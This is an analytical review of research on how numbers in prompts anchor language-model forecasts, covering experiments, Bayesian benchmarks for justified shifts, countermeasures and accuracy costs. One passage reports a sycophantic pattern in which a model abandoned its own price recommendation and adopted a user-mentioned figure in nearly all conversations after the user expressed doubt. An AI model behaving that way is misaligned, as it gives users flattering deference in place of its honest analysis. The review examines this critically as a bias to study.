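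This suggests that forecasts could be more vulnerable to anchoring than the factual results imply. A model estimating the chance that Corvane Air will launch its route by March may find 25%, 35% and 45% almost equally plausible, so even a slight influence could change which figure it gives. This is an inference from factual questions that nobody has tested on forecasts. Such a shift would still be unreasonable, because being unsure is a reason to give more weight to good evidence but no reason to give any to a random number.

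Confidence in this sense is different from the probability in the forecast. A model can be certain that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no anchor should change that answer. It might also answer 50% about Corvane for lack of a better estimate, and give 35% or 60% on other runs. The stated probability is the same in both cases, so an experimenter would have to measure confidence another way, such as by how much the model's forecasts vary when the same prompt is repeated.

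The protocol described earlier could test this inference with little extra work. If confidence makes forecasts less sensitive to anchors, the questions with the most variable unanchored forecasts should show the largest average shifts towards the anchors. The analysis needs to keep the sign of each shift, because questions with variable forecasts would show larger absolute differences even if the anchors had no effect.

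High accuracy on a forecasting benchmark wouldn't show that a model resists anchoring either. A forecaster can be accurate on average but unsure about individual questions, and in Owusu and Feldman's results, accuracy did not protect a model from anchoring when it was unsure.

Owusu and Feldman's other main finding was that high anchors had more influence than low ones, which could bias a whole set of forecasts. Suppose a model's unanchored forecast is 20%, and it moves 5% of the way towards any number it is shown. An anchor of 90% raises the forecast by 3.5 points, but an anchor of 10% lowers it by only 0.5 points. If most of the unanchored forecasts in a set are low, random numbers will therefore push the average up even when the model moves the same fraction of the way towards high and low anchors. A larger fraction for high anchors would increase this error, and averaging over many questions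 would not remove it.

The opposite would happen on questions with high unanchored forecasts, where low anchors are further away. It isn't clear whether high anchors would still pull more strongly there. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a pattern found with factual quantities that have no upper limit, such as populations, may change or disappear with probabilities.

### What researchers have found inside models

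Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that carry an anchor's influence. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes on internal values called activations. In activation patching, a form of causal tracing, a researcher runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer shifts toward the first. If it does, that activation carries some of the difference between the prompts.

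With this method, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* found that anchoring mainly involved the early layers, and that the words connected with the effect mattered less than the researchers had expected. They concluded that the influence is shallow and that other information in the prompt might dilute it. They also counted how often the reasoning models mentioned the anchor in their written reasoning, and found only a correlation between reasoning and weaker anchoring.

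*Anchors in the Machine* attributed changes in a model's output to parts of the prompt. It divided the prompt into fields, one of which contained the anchor, and calculated a Banzhaf value for each, a measure from game theory:

> Banzhaf value of a field = average change in an answer's log-probability when the field is added, over all combinations of the other fields

With four fields, for example, the other three can be combined in eight ways, so the calculation compares eight pairs of prompts. The average over these pairs measures how much the anchor contributes across different contexts. The six open models mostly shifted towards the anchors, but by substantially different amounts. This method measures how much a piece of text influences the output, but doesn't show how the model produces that effect internally.

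*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* looked for the circuits behind anchoring in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together account for a behaviour. Patching every candidate separately would take too long, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from the model's gradients. Circuits found by tracing the connections between components reproduced the anchoring signal more faithfully than those found by tracing the components alone.

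Within one model, a circuit found with low anchors also worked well for high anchors, so both probably act through much of the same pathway. If so, the stronger pull of high anchors doesn't require a separate mechanism. Small circuits transferred less reliably between a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and the version trained further to follow instructions. That agrees with Owusu and Feldman's finding that this later training affects how much a model anchors, and it means that a circuit found in one version may not explain anchoring in the next. Outside researchers can't repeat this kind of work on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, because it requires access to a model's activations.

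## When is it right for a forecast to move towards a number in the prompt?

Most numbers in real forecasting prompts are at least weak evidence about the outcome, so it is reasonable for a forecast to move somewhat towards them. We therefore need to know how large a shift should have been before we call it anchoring.

### How far a source's record justifies moving

Suppose a model has read about Corvane Air and gives its Porto route a 30% chance of opening in time. It then learns that another forecaster says 86%. If the model knows that forecaster's record, Bayes' rule gives the right response:

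> New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio
>
> Likelihood ratio = how often the source says about 86% when the answer is yes ÷ how often it says about 86% when the answer is no

A 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Suppose the other forecaster gave a probability of about 86% for 30% of the past questions that resolved yes and for 10% of those that resolved no. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the new odds are 1.29, which is a probability of 56%. A random-number generator produces 86 equally often whichever way the question resolves, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 30%.

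The table repeats the calculation for sources of different quality. It assumes that each source is equally reliable whether it gives 14% or 86%.

| Source | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after 86% | Forecast after 14% | Justified anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| Weak forecaster | 1.5 | 39.1% | 22.2% | 0.23 |
| Good forecaster | 3 | 56.3% | 12.5% | 0.61 |
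| Excellent forecaster | 6 | 72.0% | 6.7% | 0.91 |

The justified shift is smaller when the model already has strong evidence. If it had started at 2%, the good forecaster's 86% should raise its forecast only to about 6%. The shift should also be smaller if the two forecasters rely on the same information. For example, if both have read the same article about landing slots, multiplying by the full ratio would count the article twice.

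A shift alone therefore doesn't prove anchoring. The airline prompt describes the source of the 86% only as "another forecaster", so any answer between 30% and 72% could be reasonable, depending on how good the model assumes that person to be. The evidence would be much stronger if a random number moved the forecast as far as a reliable one, which Jhang tested with the two labels. A shift larger than the source's record warrants would also be evidence of anchoring. To measure that, an experimenter could state the source's record in the prompt and vary it, or use a source whose record is public.

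### Crowd forecasts and market prices

Prediction market prices are often very good forecasts. For each question taken from a market or forecasting platform, ForecastBench supplies the crowd forecast from when it compiled the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that repeating this forecast on 200 such questions gave an average Brier score of 0.034. The paper also tested four search-based systems with the crowd forecast in their prompts. The best did slightly better than the crowd forecast alone, but the difference could be chance, and two of the others did slightly worse on the questions they answered. A bot that copied the crowd forecast would have an anchoring index of 1 and would be hard to beat on these questions.

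How much weight a market price deserves depends on the market and the forecaster. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that combines the forecasts of several search agents, and estimated which weighted average of the market price and the system's forecast would have given the lowest Brier score. The main test used 322 actively traded markets, with forecasts at five dates for each. The best weights were 0.67 for the price and 0.33 for the system. With those weights, a market price of 80% and a system forecast of 50% combine to about 70%. The weighted average had a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the system alone.

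On a smaller set of 76 ForecastBench questions, the best weight for the price was only 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.58. The system's score in this comparison, 0.075, matches that of the version with the price in its prompt, so the forecasts may already have included the information in the prices. The low weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the prices contained little information.

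Alur and colleagues also tested the effect of showing the price on the same ForecastBench questions:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model without search, shown the price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, not shown the price | 0.085 |
| Model with search, shown the price | 0.075 |

Without search, seeing the price improved the model's forecasts, but copying the price would have improved them more. The model probably gave the price too little weight, although a difference of 0.007 on so few questions could be chance. With search, the model had good reason to depart from the price, and its forecasts were more accurate than the price alone.

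An older experiment also suggests that models don't make the best use of crowd forecasts. For *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 in late 2023 to forecast 31 binary questions from a Metaculus tournament. They then gave each model the median human forecast and invited it to revise its answer. They told the model that single forecasters rarely beat the crowd but that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked it to explain how it had balanced the two risks.

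Seeing the human median improved GPT-4's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But both models would have scored slightly better, 0.13 and 0.14, if they had averaged their first forecast with the median instead of deciding for themselves how far to move. The evidence that averaging was better is weaker than the reported p-values of 0.011 and 0.001 suggest, because the tests treated three forecasts of the same question as independent.

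The models moved further when they had started further from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. These correlations don't show what share of the gap the models closed, because they could be just as high if a model always moved a tenth of the way or nine-tenths of the way. The Brier scores don't show this either, since moving too little and moving too far can both do worse than averaging. The models gave their forecasts as ranges, and they usually narrowed a range when the human median fell inside it, which was sensible. For GPT-4, the average width fell from about 18 points to 14.

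In Prophet Arena, the prompts for more recent models included market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that, for a sample of 100 events, forecasts based on prices alone were on average nearly as accurate as those based on prices and news. Across all 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

On questions that resolved yes, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market did, especially when the price was close to 100%, so they weren't simply copying it. The paper interprets this as caution. Because the comparison covers only outcomes that happened, it can't distinguish caution from a general tendency to give low probabilities. Some distance from the price may also have been justified, since GPT-5's probabilities differed from the actual frequency of events by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared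 with 6.9 for the market's.

The right weight to give a market price also changes over time. Several leading models in Prophet Arena were more accurate than the market well before an event resolved, but the market was more accurate in the final hours, when prices reacted quickly to news. A model that always moved the same share of the way towards the price would follow it too closely early on, or not closely enough near the end. About three-quarters of the events were sports events, where news during a match can change the odds within minutes, so the pattern may be weaker for politics or economics.

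### Past values, thresholds and dates

Past values can be very useful or almost useless for forecasting, depending on the quantity. Share prices are close to a random walk, so today's price is about the best available forecast of next month's, and a numeric forecast should stay near it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that no system it compared did better than chance at predicting whether a share would rise above its current price. A temperature reading from April, however, is a poor forecast for July. The language model in the paper's own system did poorly on seasonal data of this kind, so the system used a simple statistical method for those questions.

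A value can also be out of date. Some ForecastBench questions ask whether a quantity will rise above its level on the day of the forecast, but the text may give its level on the day the question was written. A forecaster who relies on that number may be using the wrong threshold.

Thresholds are often mildly informative because question writers tend to choose values whose outcome is in doubt. Hardly anyone would ask whether Tesla will deliver more than ten cars next quarter. Suppose a forecaster expects 350,000 deliveries, with a standard error of 50,000, and then sees a question about whether Tesla will deliver more than 400,000. The forecaster might treat the threshold as the writer's own rough estimate, with a standard error of 100,000. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each estimate should get a weight proportional to one over its squared error:

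> New estimate = 0.8 × 350,000 + 0.2 × 400,000 = 360,000

Moving the forecast a fifth of the way towards the threshold is reasonable here. It changes the answer to the binary question only slightly, raising the probability of more than 400,000 deliveries from 16% to 19%.

This reasoning fails if the writer chose the threshold for some other reason. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 24 quantities, the thresholds were extreme by design, so subjects who took them for plausible values were misled. ForecastBench creates many of its questions by applying a fixed rule to a database, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives the share that resolved yes for each kind:

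| Question | Resolved yes |
|---|---|
| Will a US economic statistic be above its current value? | 42% |
| Will a share price be above its current value? | 58% |
| Will the measure of armed conflict in a country increase at all? | 23% |
| Will it increase tenfold? | 0% |
| Will a chess player's rating be at least 1% higher? | 1% |

When the threshold is the current value of a share or an economic statistic, the outcome is uncertain. But the tenfold threshold comes from a formula, so a forecaster who took it as a sign that such an increase was plausible would be wrong nearly every time.

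Even when people write the questions, an uncertain outcome may not have a 50% chance. In a Metaculus bot tournament from spring 2025, only 22% of the 113 binary questions resolved yes. Prediction markets also offer many thresholds for the same quantity. One Polymarket event asked what price Bitcoin would hit in May 2026, with options from below $30,000 to above $150,000. The full set of options shows roughly which prices the market's creators considered possible, but a bot that receives only the $150,000 question could mistake that number for someone's expectation.

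Dates raise a similar problem. Many questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved on 1 July 2025 because that was the tournament's deadline. A forecaster needs the date to know how much time is left, but it doesn't suggest that anyone expected the events to happen around then. The deadline in the Corvane question, 1 March 2027, would be a useful hint about the airline's plans if the writer had taken it from the airline's announcement, but not if it were just the end of a tournament.

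### Rumoured figures in the news

Models can give a good market price too little weight and still be misled by a weak figure in a news report. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 prediction-market questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets that predated each question. One question was whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, one model correctly said no, with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it wrongly said yes, with a confidence of 0.65.

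Karkar and Chopra attribute this to anchoring on a rumour. The forecast also seems not to reflect the exact condition, since a tariff of 150% is not above 150%. The number in the headlines matched the number in the question, which may have made the rumour look more relevant than it was.

In another example, a model was asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. It correctly answered no, but changed its answer to yes after reading about record highs and analysts' targets of 6,100. Analysts' targets are usually set for months ahead, so they are weak evidence about the index on a particular day.

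These cases show that models can make such mistakes, but Karkar and Chopra don't report how often this happens. One wrong forecast also doesn't prove that a shift was unreasonable, because an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about a third of the time. Across all the questions, adding news lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 2 to 4 percentage points and raised GPT-5's by about 3. On 150 questions, 3 points is about five answers, so these differences could be due to chance.

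A controlled test would change only the figure in an article and how firmly the article supports it. One version could say that officials had signed an order for a 160% tariff, and another that an unnamed commentator expected one. If a model's forecast rose equally in both cases, it would be responding to the number regardless of the quality of the evidence.

### The same number from different people

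Cohen and Hage-Youssef used this kind of control in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a launch price for an organic cotton T-shirt, given its production cost, the target profit margin and the price ranges of competing products. With no suggested price, the median recommendation was $65 from Claude Haiku 4.5 and $58 from GPT-5.4 Mini. Other prompts added a sentence saying that a source, such as an intern or the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a price. The researchers ran each combination of price and source 300 times.

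When the suggested price was moderately high, its source seemed to make no difference to how far GPT-5.4 Mini's average shifted. A suggestion of $70 raised the average by about $11 compared with no suggestion, whether it came from an intern or from McKinsey.

But the added sentence also had an effect that wasn't due to the number. When an intern suggested $58, almost exactly the model's usual price, the model's average price rose from about $57 to $63. Comparing a high suggestion with a low one from the same source removes most of this effect, so the table compares the moderately high and low suggestions, which were $78 and $52 for Claude and $70 and $47 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The anchoring indices are calculated from the average shifts that Cohen and Hage-Youssef report.

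| Source of the suggested price | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Unnamed consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Unspecified "previous analysis" | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Both models gave the least weight to the intern and the most to McKinsey, so neither was responding to the number alone. GPT-5.4 Mini followed every source more closely than Claude did. The experiment can't show whether either model moved too far, because the T-shirt has no correct price and the sources have no track record. Both models gave the unattributed "previous analysis" almost as much weight as McKinsey, which is a concern for forecasting because news reports often contain figures without a clear source.

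The models also gave less weight to implausible prices. A suggestion of $1,000 raised Claude's average by only $0.48 and GPT-5.4 Mini's by $5.55. A suggestion of $10 lowered Claude's average by $0.91 and GPT-5.4 Mini's by $5.26, which is hard to justify when the brief shows that the shirt cost more than $10 to make.

Making the brief less informative had little effect on how far the models' answers moved towards the suggested numbers. A Bayesian adviser with less evidence should rely more on other people's suggestions, so this may be another sign that the models weighted those suggestions badly. But the shorter brief still included the production cost and competitors' prices, and the missing details may not have mattered much.

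The timing of the suggestion made a much larger difference. In a separate test, the model first recommended a price, and the user then asked whether it was sure and mentioned the suggestion. With suggestions of $52, $65 and $78, Claude switched to exactly the suggested price in at least 97% of conversations, largely regardless of the source. GPT-5.4 Mini switched less often, in 26% to 66% of conversations for the equivalent prices. When an intern's suggestion of $78 was instead in the original prompt, Claude's average recommendation moved only about a third of the way towards it.

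An intern's opinion is equally good evidence whether it comes before or after the model's answer. The user's doubt might justify moving the answer a little further, but not abandoning the original analysis. A chatbot could make the same mistake in forecasting if someone asks it for a probability, receives an answer and then mentions a number they have seen elsewhere.

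## Which countermeasures reduce the shift?

Telling the model to ignore the number has had mixed results, and so has asking it to reason more carefully. Removing the number from the prompt should work better, but nobody seems to have tested this on forecasts.

### Instructions and reasoning prompts

Lou and Sun tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using the 12 questions from the forecasting game in which the second hint was mostly an invented expert's prediction. They told the models either to reason step by step, to state their principles before answering, to ignore the expert's answer, or to reflect on their reasoning and correct any mistakes.

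One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 PM on a Sunday. Both versions gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, as a hint, but the expert predicted 60°F in one and 76°F in the other. For this question, the table shows the difference between the average answers to the two versions. It also shows the average anchoring index for all 12 questions, calculated from the differences that Lou and Sun report.

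| Prompt | Ottawa, GPT-4 | Ottawa, GPT-4o | Average index, GPT-4 | Average index, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.7°F | 15.3°F | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.0°F | 15.9°F | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 15.5°F | 14.8°F | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the expert | 13.9°F | 15.6°F | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 15.0°F | 14.9°F | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the prompts lowered either model's average index by more than about 0.01. All four raised GPT-4o's index, though with only 12 questions the increases could be due to chance.

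The experts' predictions were relevant information, so a model that reasoned carefully might still have relied on them. Three of the four prompts could therefore have improved the model's reasoning without lowering the index. The instruction to ignore the expert is a fairer test, because a model that followed it would have had an index of about 0. But the published prompt combines that instruction with requests for principles and step-by-step reasoning, so it doesn't show what the instruction would do alone.

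A warning worked better in the summary-grading test by Kapetanovic and colleagues. It almost removed the influence of the earlier score's value, but not the overall drop in grades. Without the warning, GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased this to 0.51. The test used one model to grade one text, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

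### Does more reasoning help?

The reasoning models in the SynAnchors comparison showed milder anchoring than most of the others, but they were also among the largest. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) better separated the effect of reasoning from that of size by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models from four families. The test used 30 management scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases.

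Across all six biases, the reasoning versions were no less biased than the versions without reasoning. In the anchoring scenarios, the anchor shifted the models' answers by an average of 16% of the answer scale. The smallest average shift was 11%, for the reasoning version of Qwen3, and the largest was 20%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. This difference could reflect a small benefit from reasoning, but five scenarios are too few to establish one.

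Kraishan also varied the limit on how much the models could reason, from zero to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). Anchoring did not reliably decrease with more reasoning. However, the limits changed the amount of reasoning less than intended. Claude used an average of only 620 tokens at the highest limit, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about forecasters that reason at much greater length.

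A simpler instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but on average by only about a tenth of the original shift. The reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Nobody knows whether the instruction would still help in a forecasting prompt with many paragraphs of news, where the model would have to list dozens of figures.

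*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested a wider range of countermeasures on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the percentage of questions that met the paper's criteria for anchoring, first when the anchor appeared in a comparison question and then when it appeared in an unrelated sentence.

| Countermeasure | Llama, comparison | Llama, unrelated | Qwen, comparison | Qwen, unrelated |
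|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 29% | 43% | 35% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 38% | 34% | 47% | 38% |
| Add background knowledge | 43% | 62% | 38% | 43% |
| Ask for a more accurate answer | 37% | 41% | 55% | 38% |
| Train on unbiased conversations | 38% | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Contrast a lower layer with the last | 37% | 39% | 43% | 35% |
| Contrast a higher layer with the last | 38% | 39% | 40% | 35% |
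| Set independent criteria first | 19% | 33% | 35% | 50% |

The layer methods change how the model selects each word by comparing the predictions of an earlier layer with those of the final one. The last method, called Anti-DP, prompts the model to consider how it would judge the question without a reference value. The model writes its own criteria in up to 128 tokens and then gives a revised answer.

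Anti-DP produced the largest improvement on comparison questions, lowering the average index from 0.39 to 0.31 for Llama and from 0.46 to 0.34 for Qwen. A second chance to answer probably doesn't explain this, because simply asking for a more accurate answer barely helped Llama and made Qwen worse. But with unrelated sentences, Anti-DP increased the share of anchored questions for both models.

Most of the other differences amount to only a few questions. The results for extra training probably understate its effect, because the researchers combined new results for the test questions with the original results for the questions used in training. Adding background knowledge may have backfired because it could introduce another number. For a question about plastic packaging thrown away by British homes, for example, the added text gave the number of households.

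### Showing both a high and a low number

Lou and Sun also gave GPT-4 both predictions in the same prompt. On eight of the 12 questions, its average answer was then almost the same as with neither prediction. For Ottawa, it was 68.5°F with both and 68.0°F with neither. In these eight cases, the answer without predictions lay between the two predictions. On the other four questions it didn't, and the average answer with both predictions stayed well away from it.

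A simple explanation is that GPT-4 roughly averaged the predictions. The average of 60°F and 76°F is 68°F, the previous Sunday's temperature, which GPT-4 had repeated when given no prediction. The two predictions for Sotheby's share price also average $59.06, the previous week's price. On such questions, a model that averages the predictions will appear unaffected by them.

The results for another question match those for the question about London's temperature. The actual temperature in London was 23°C, and GPT-4 answered 16°C without a prediction and 22°C with both predictions. By Lou and Sun's standard, the method failed on the London question because 22°C is far from the unanchored answer, but 22°C was also much more accurate.

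This method therefore does not always cancel irrelevant anchors. If a model would otherwise give Corvane Air's new route a 20% chance, showing it 10% and 90% could draw the forecast up towards their midpoint of 50%. The user would need to know the unanchored forecast to choose numbers that balance each other, and could then use that forecast instead. Showing several informed predictions can still be worthwhile, because together they provide more evidence than one.

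### Asking for several estimates

Jhang tested a format in which the model gives five estimates and a weight for each, and a program calculates their weighted average. In one example about an invented person, a model gave probabilities of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. Their weighted average was 1.925%, compared with 2% when the model gave a single answer.

The average of several guesses from the same person can be more accurate than a single guess, because some errors cancel out. A model's five estimates are less independent, since it writes them in a single response with the anchor and its earlier estimates in its context. The same anchor could therefore shift all five.

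For random numbers, the format lowered the average anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. Neither change is strong evidence, because both models' single-answer results were extremely noisy. In Qwen3-8B, the format may just have produced fewer wild answers. Jhang formally tested the format's effect on this index only in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found no significant difference, but that model had almost no measurable anchoring to remove.

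The format can also make answers less accurate. In a later experiment by Jhang on probability problems, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using a weighted average instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so asking for weights seems to have made the estimates themselves worse.

### Warnings in forecasting prompts

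*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested an anti-anchoring instruction on real forecasting questions. The researchers compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 binary ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which all had training cutoffs in July 2024 or earlier.

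The model was instructed to make sure its prediction was "not influenced by initial values or assumptions" and to focus only on the evidence provided. The instruction had no clear effect on accuracy. Compared with the plain request, the average Brier score was 0.001 worse in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, and 0.005 better in a simpler analysis. Neither difference was statistically significant.

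These results don't show whether the instruction reduced anchoring. The prompts contained the question but no news and no deliberately inserted anchor, so there may have been very little anchoring to reduce. Even if the instruction made models immune to random numbers, their Brier scores on questions without such numbers could stay the same.

An improvement in the Brier score wouldn't have proved that anchoring fell either. A model that gives a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If an instruction lowers its forecasts to 80%, the score improves to 0.22, even if an anchor would still move the forecasts just as far. The anti-anchoring instruction could have had a similar effect, because it produced the most cautious forecasts of all 38 prompts, an average of 11.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request.

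Ignoring initial values can also be bad advice when they are informative. Another prompt, to start from the historical frequency of similar events and adjust from there, improved the Brier score by 0.011 in the main analysis and 0.016 in the simpler one, although only the second result was statistically significant. A prompt to generate five candidate answers before choosing the best one made the score 0.033 worse, the largest change in the study.

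To test an anti-anchoring instruction properly, an experimenter would ask each question with a high and a low random number, both with and without the instruction. If the average anchoring index fell from 0.08 to 0.02, the instruction would have reduced anchoring, even if the Brier score did not improve. Repeating the experiment with market prices in place of random numbers would show whether the instruction also made the model give too little weight to useful numbers.

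### Removing irrelevant numbers

The closest test of removing information, rather than asking a model to ignore it, concerns race and gender. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the same model's answer to the case with race and gender removed.

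The table shows the average distance between the two answers, measured in log-odds and ignoring direction.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

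All three countermeasures partly reduced the systematic differences between groups, but they also moved the answers further from those the model gave when it actually lacked the information. An anti-anchoring instruction could similarly bring the high-anchor and low-anchor forecasts closer together while moving both away from the unanchored forecast, so a test should measure both distances.

Christian and Mazor then let each model send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself, which could not see the original conversation. If the redaction is complete, the removed information can't affect the copy's answer. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option in only 24% of cases, and about a third of its redacted prompts still contained gendered pronouns. Having a separate program redact every prompt would be more reliable.

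For the Corvane question, one model could remove the phone's battery level and the in-flight magazine's page count, then pass the remaining text to another model in a new session. Deciding what is irrelevant is hard. Deleting every number would also remove the deadline, and a conservative filter might keep an unsourced percentage because it looks like evidence. The filtering model also has to read the anchor, although it doesn't have to make a forecast.

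*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a model checks a prompt for biases, identifies their type and rewrites the prompt, repeating the process if necessary. The paper reports higher average accuracy than earlier methods, but the average covers several biases, so it doesn't show how well the method removes numerical anchors.

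No published study seems to have tested such a filter on forecasts. An experimenter could add it to the protocol described earlier and measure how much of the difference between forecasts under the high and low prompts remains. They would also need to count how many useful numbers the filter deleted.

### Forecasting before seeing the crowd forecast

Crowd forecasts and market prices are too useful to discard, so a different approach suits them. The model can forecast first, without seeing the crowd forecast, and a program can then combine the two using a weight chosen from past results. This prevents the crowd forecast from anchoring the model's, and the user can see exactly how much each contributes.

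Revealing the crowd forecast later in the same conversation is riskier because the model may switch to it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always did with suggested T-shirt prices. For GPT-4 and Claude 2, averaging the model's forecast with the crowd's worked slightly better than letting the model revise its own.

Some forecasting systems already start with independent forecasts. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which tests whether deliberation improves forecasts, has models forecast independently in the first round. The prompt requires each model to explain why its forecast is not higher or lower. Forecasting independently keeps the models from anchoring on one another's numbers in that round, but a number in the shared research report could still influence them all.

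*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) combined model forecasts with market and crowd forecasts. In a separate evaluation on 1,173 questions, the combination improved the Brier score by 0.0023, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049. The interval includes zero, so the benefit of combining forecasts is inconclusive. The result also doesn't show whether hiding the crowd forecast at first matters.

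No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of withholding the crowd forecast until the model has given its first answer. A direct test would compare this procedure, on the same questions, with showing the crowd forecast at the start and with combining the model's forecast and the crowd's outside the conversation. Using real crowd forecasts would show which procedure is most accurate, and replacing them with random numbers labelled as random would show how much anchoring occurs under each.

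The delay also fails if the model finds the number itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a system with search can retrieve the relevant prediction market and copy its probability. If the model is supposed to forecast independently, its search tool therefore needs to block prediction markets and remove their prices from news articles, at least until the model has recorded its first forecast.

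## How much accuracy would anchoring cost a forecaster?

If an irrelevant number moves a calibrated forecast by 5 percentage points, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.0025, about half the gap between the leading AI system and superforecasters on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions. A 1-point shift worsens it by only 0.0001, so the loss is probably negligible for the commercial models whose forecasts barely moved when they were shown numbers labelled random. Anchoring can do much more harm when events are rare, or when users' decisions depend on which side of a cutoff a forecast falls.

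### The expected change in Brier score

Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *q*. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, the Brier score is:

> Expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the p(1 − p) part, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The rest is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. If an anchor moves the forecast from q to q + d, only the penalty changes:

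> Change in expected Brier score = (q + d − p)² − (q − p)² = d² + 2d(q − p)

The d² part is always a loss. The other part is a loss if the anchor pulls the forecast away from the true probability, and a gain if it pulls the forecast toward it.

| Forecast without anchor | True probability | Forecast with anchor | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 75% | +0.0025 |
| 80% | 70% | 75% | −0.0075 |
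| 80% | 70% | 85% | +0.0125 |

An irrelevant number can therefore improve an overconfident forecast by luck. But if random anchors pull the 80% forecast down to 75% as often as up to 85%, the average change is a loss of 0.0025, or d², the same as for the calibrated forecast.

Most random numbers between 0 and 100 would pull a 90% forecast towards the middle, though, because they are below 90. Suppose the true probability is 80% and the forecaster moves a tenth of the way towards any number it sees. Numbers drawn evenly from the whole range would improve its expected Brier score by about 0.0056. Lowering the forecast by 4 points, the average effect of those numbers, would improve it by 0.0064. So a better score after adding irrelevant numbers would be a sign of overconfidence, and correcting the forecasts directly would work better.

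The next table shows how much accuracy a forecaster would lose at different anchoring indices. It assumes that the calibrated forecast is 50% and that anchors of 10% and 90% shift it equally far in opposite directions.

| Anchoring index | Shift in each direction | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 points | 0.00006 |
| 0.05 | 2 points | 0.0004 |
| 0.10 | 4 points | 0.0016 |
| 0.45 | 18 points | 0.0324 |

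Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an anchoring index of 0.02 for numbers labelled random, and GPT-4 averaged about 0.45 in the forecasting game. Both results come from numeric estimates, and many of the hints given to GPT-4 were informative. These accuracy losses would therefore apply only if irrelevant numbers moved probabilities by the same fraction.

### Rare events and the logarithmic score

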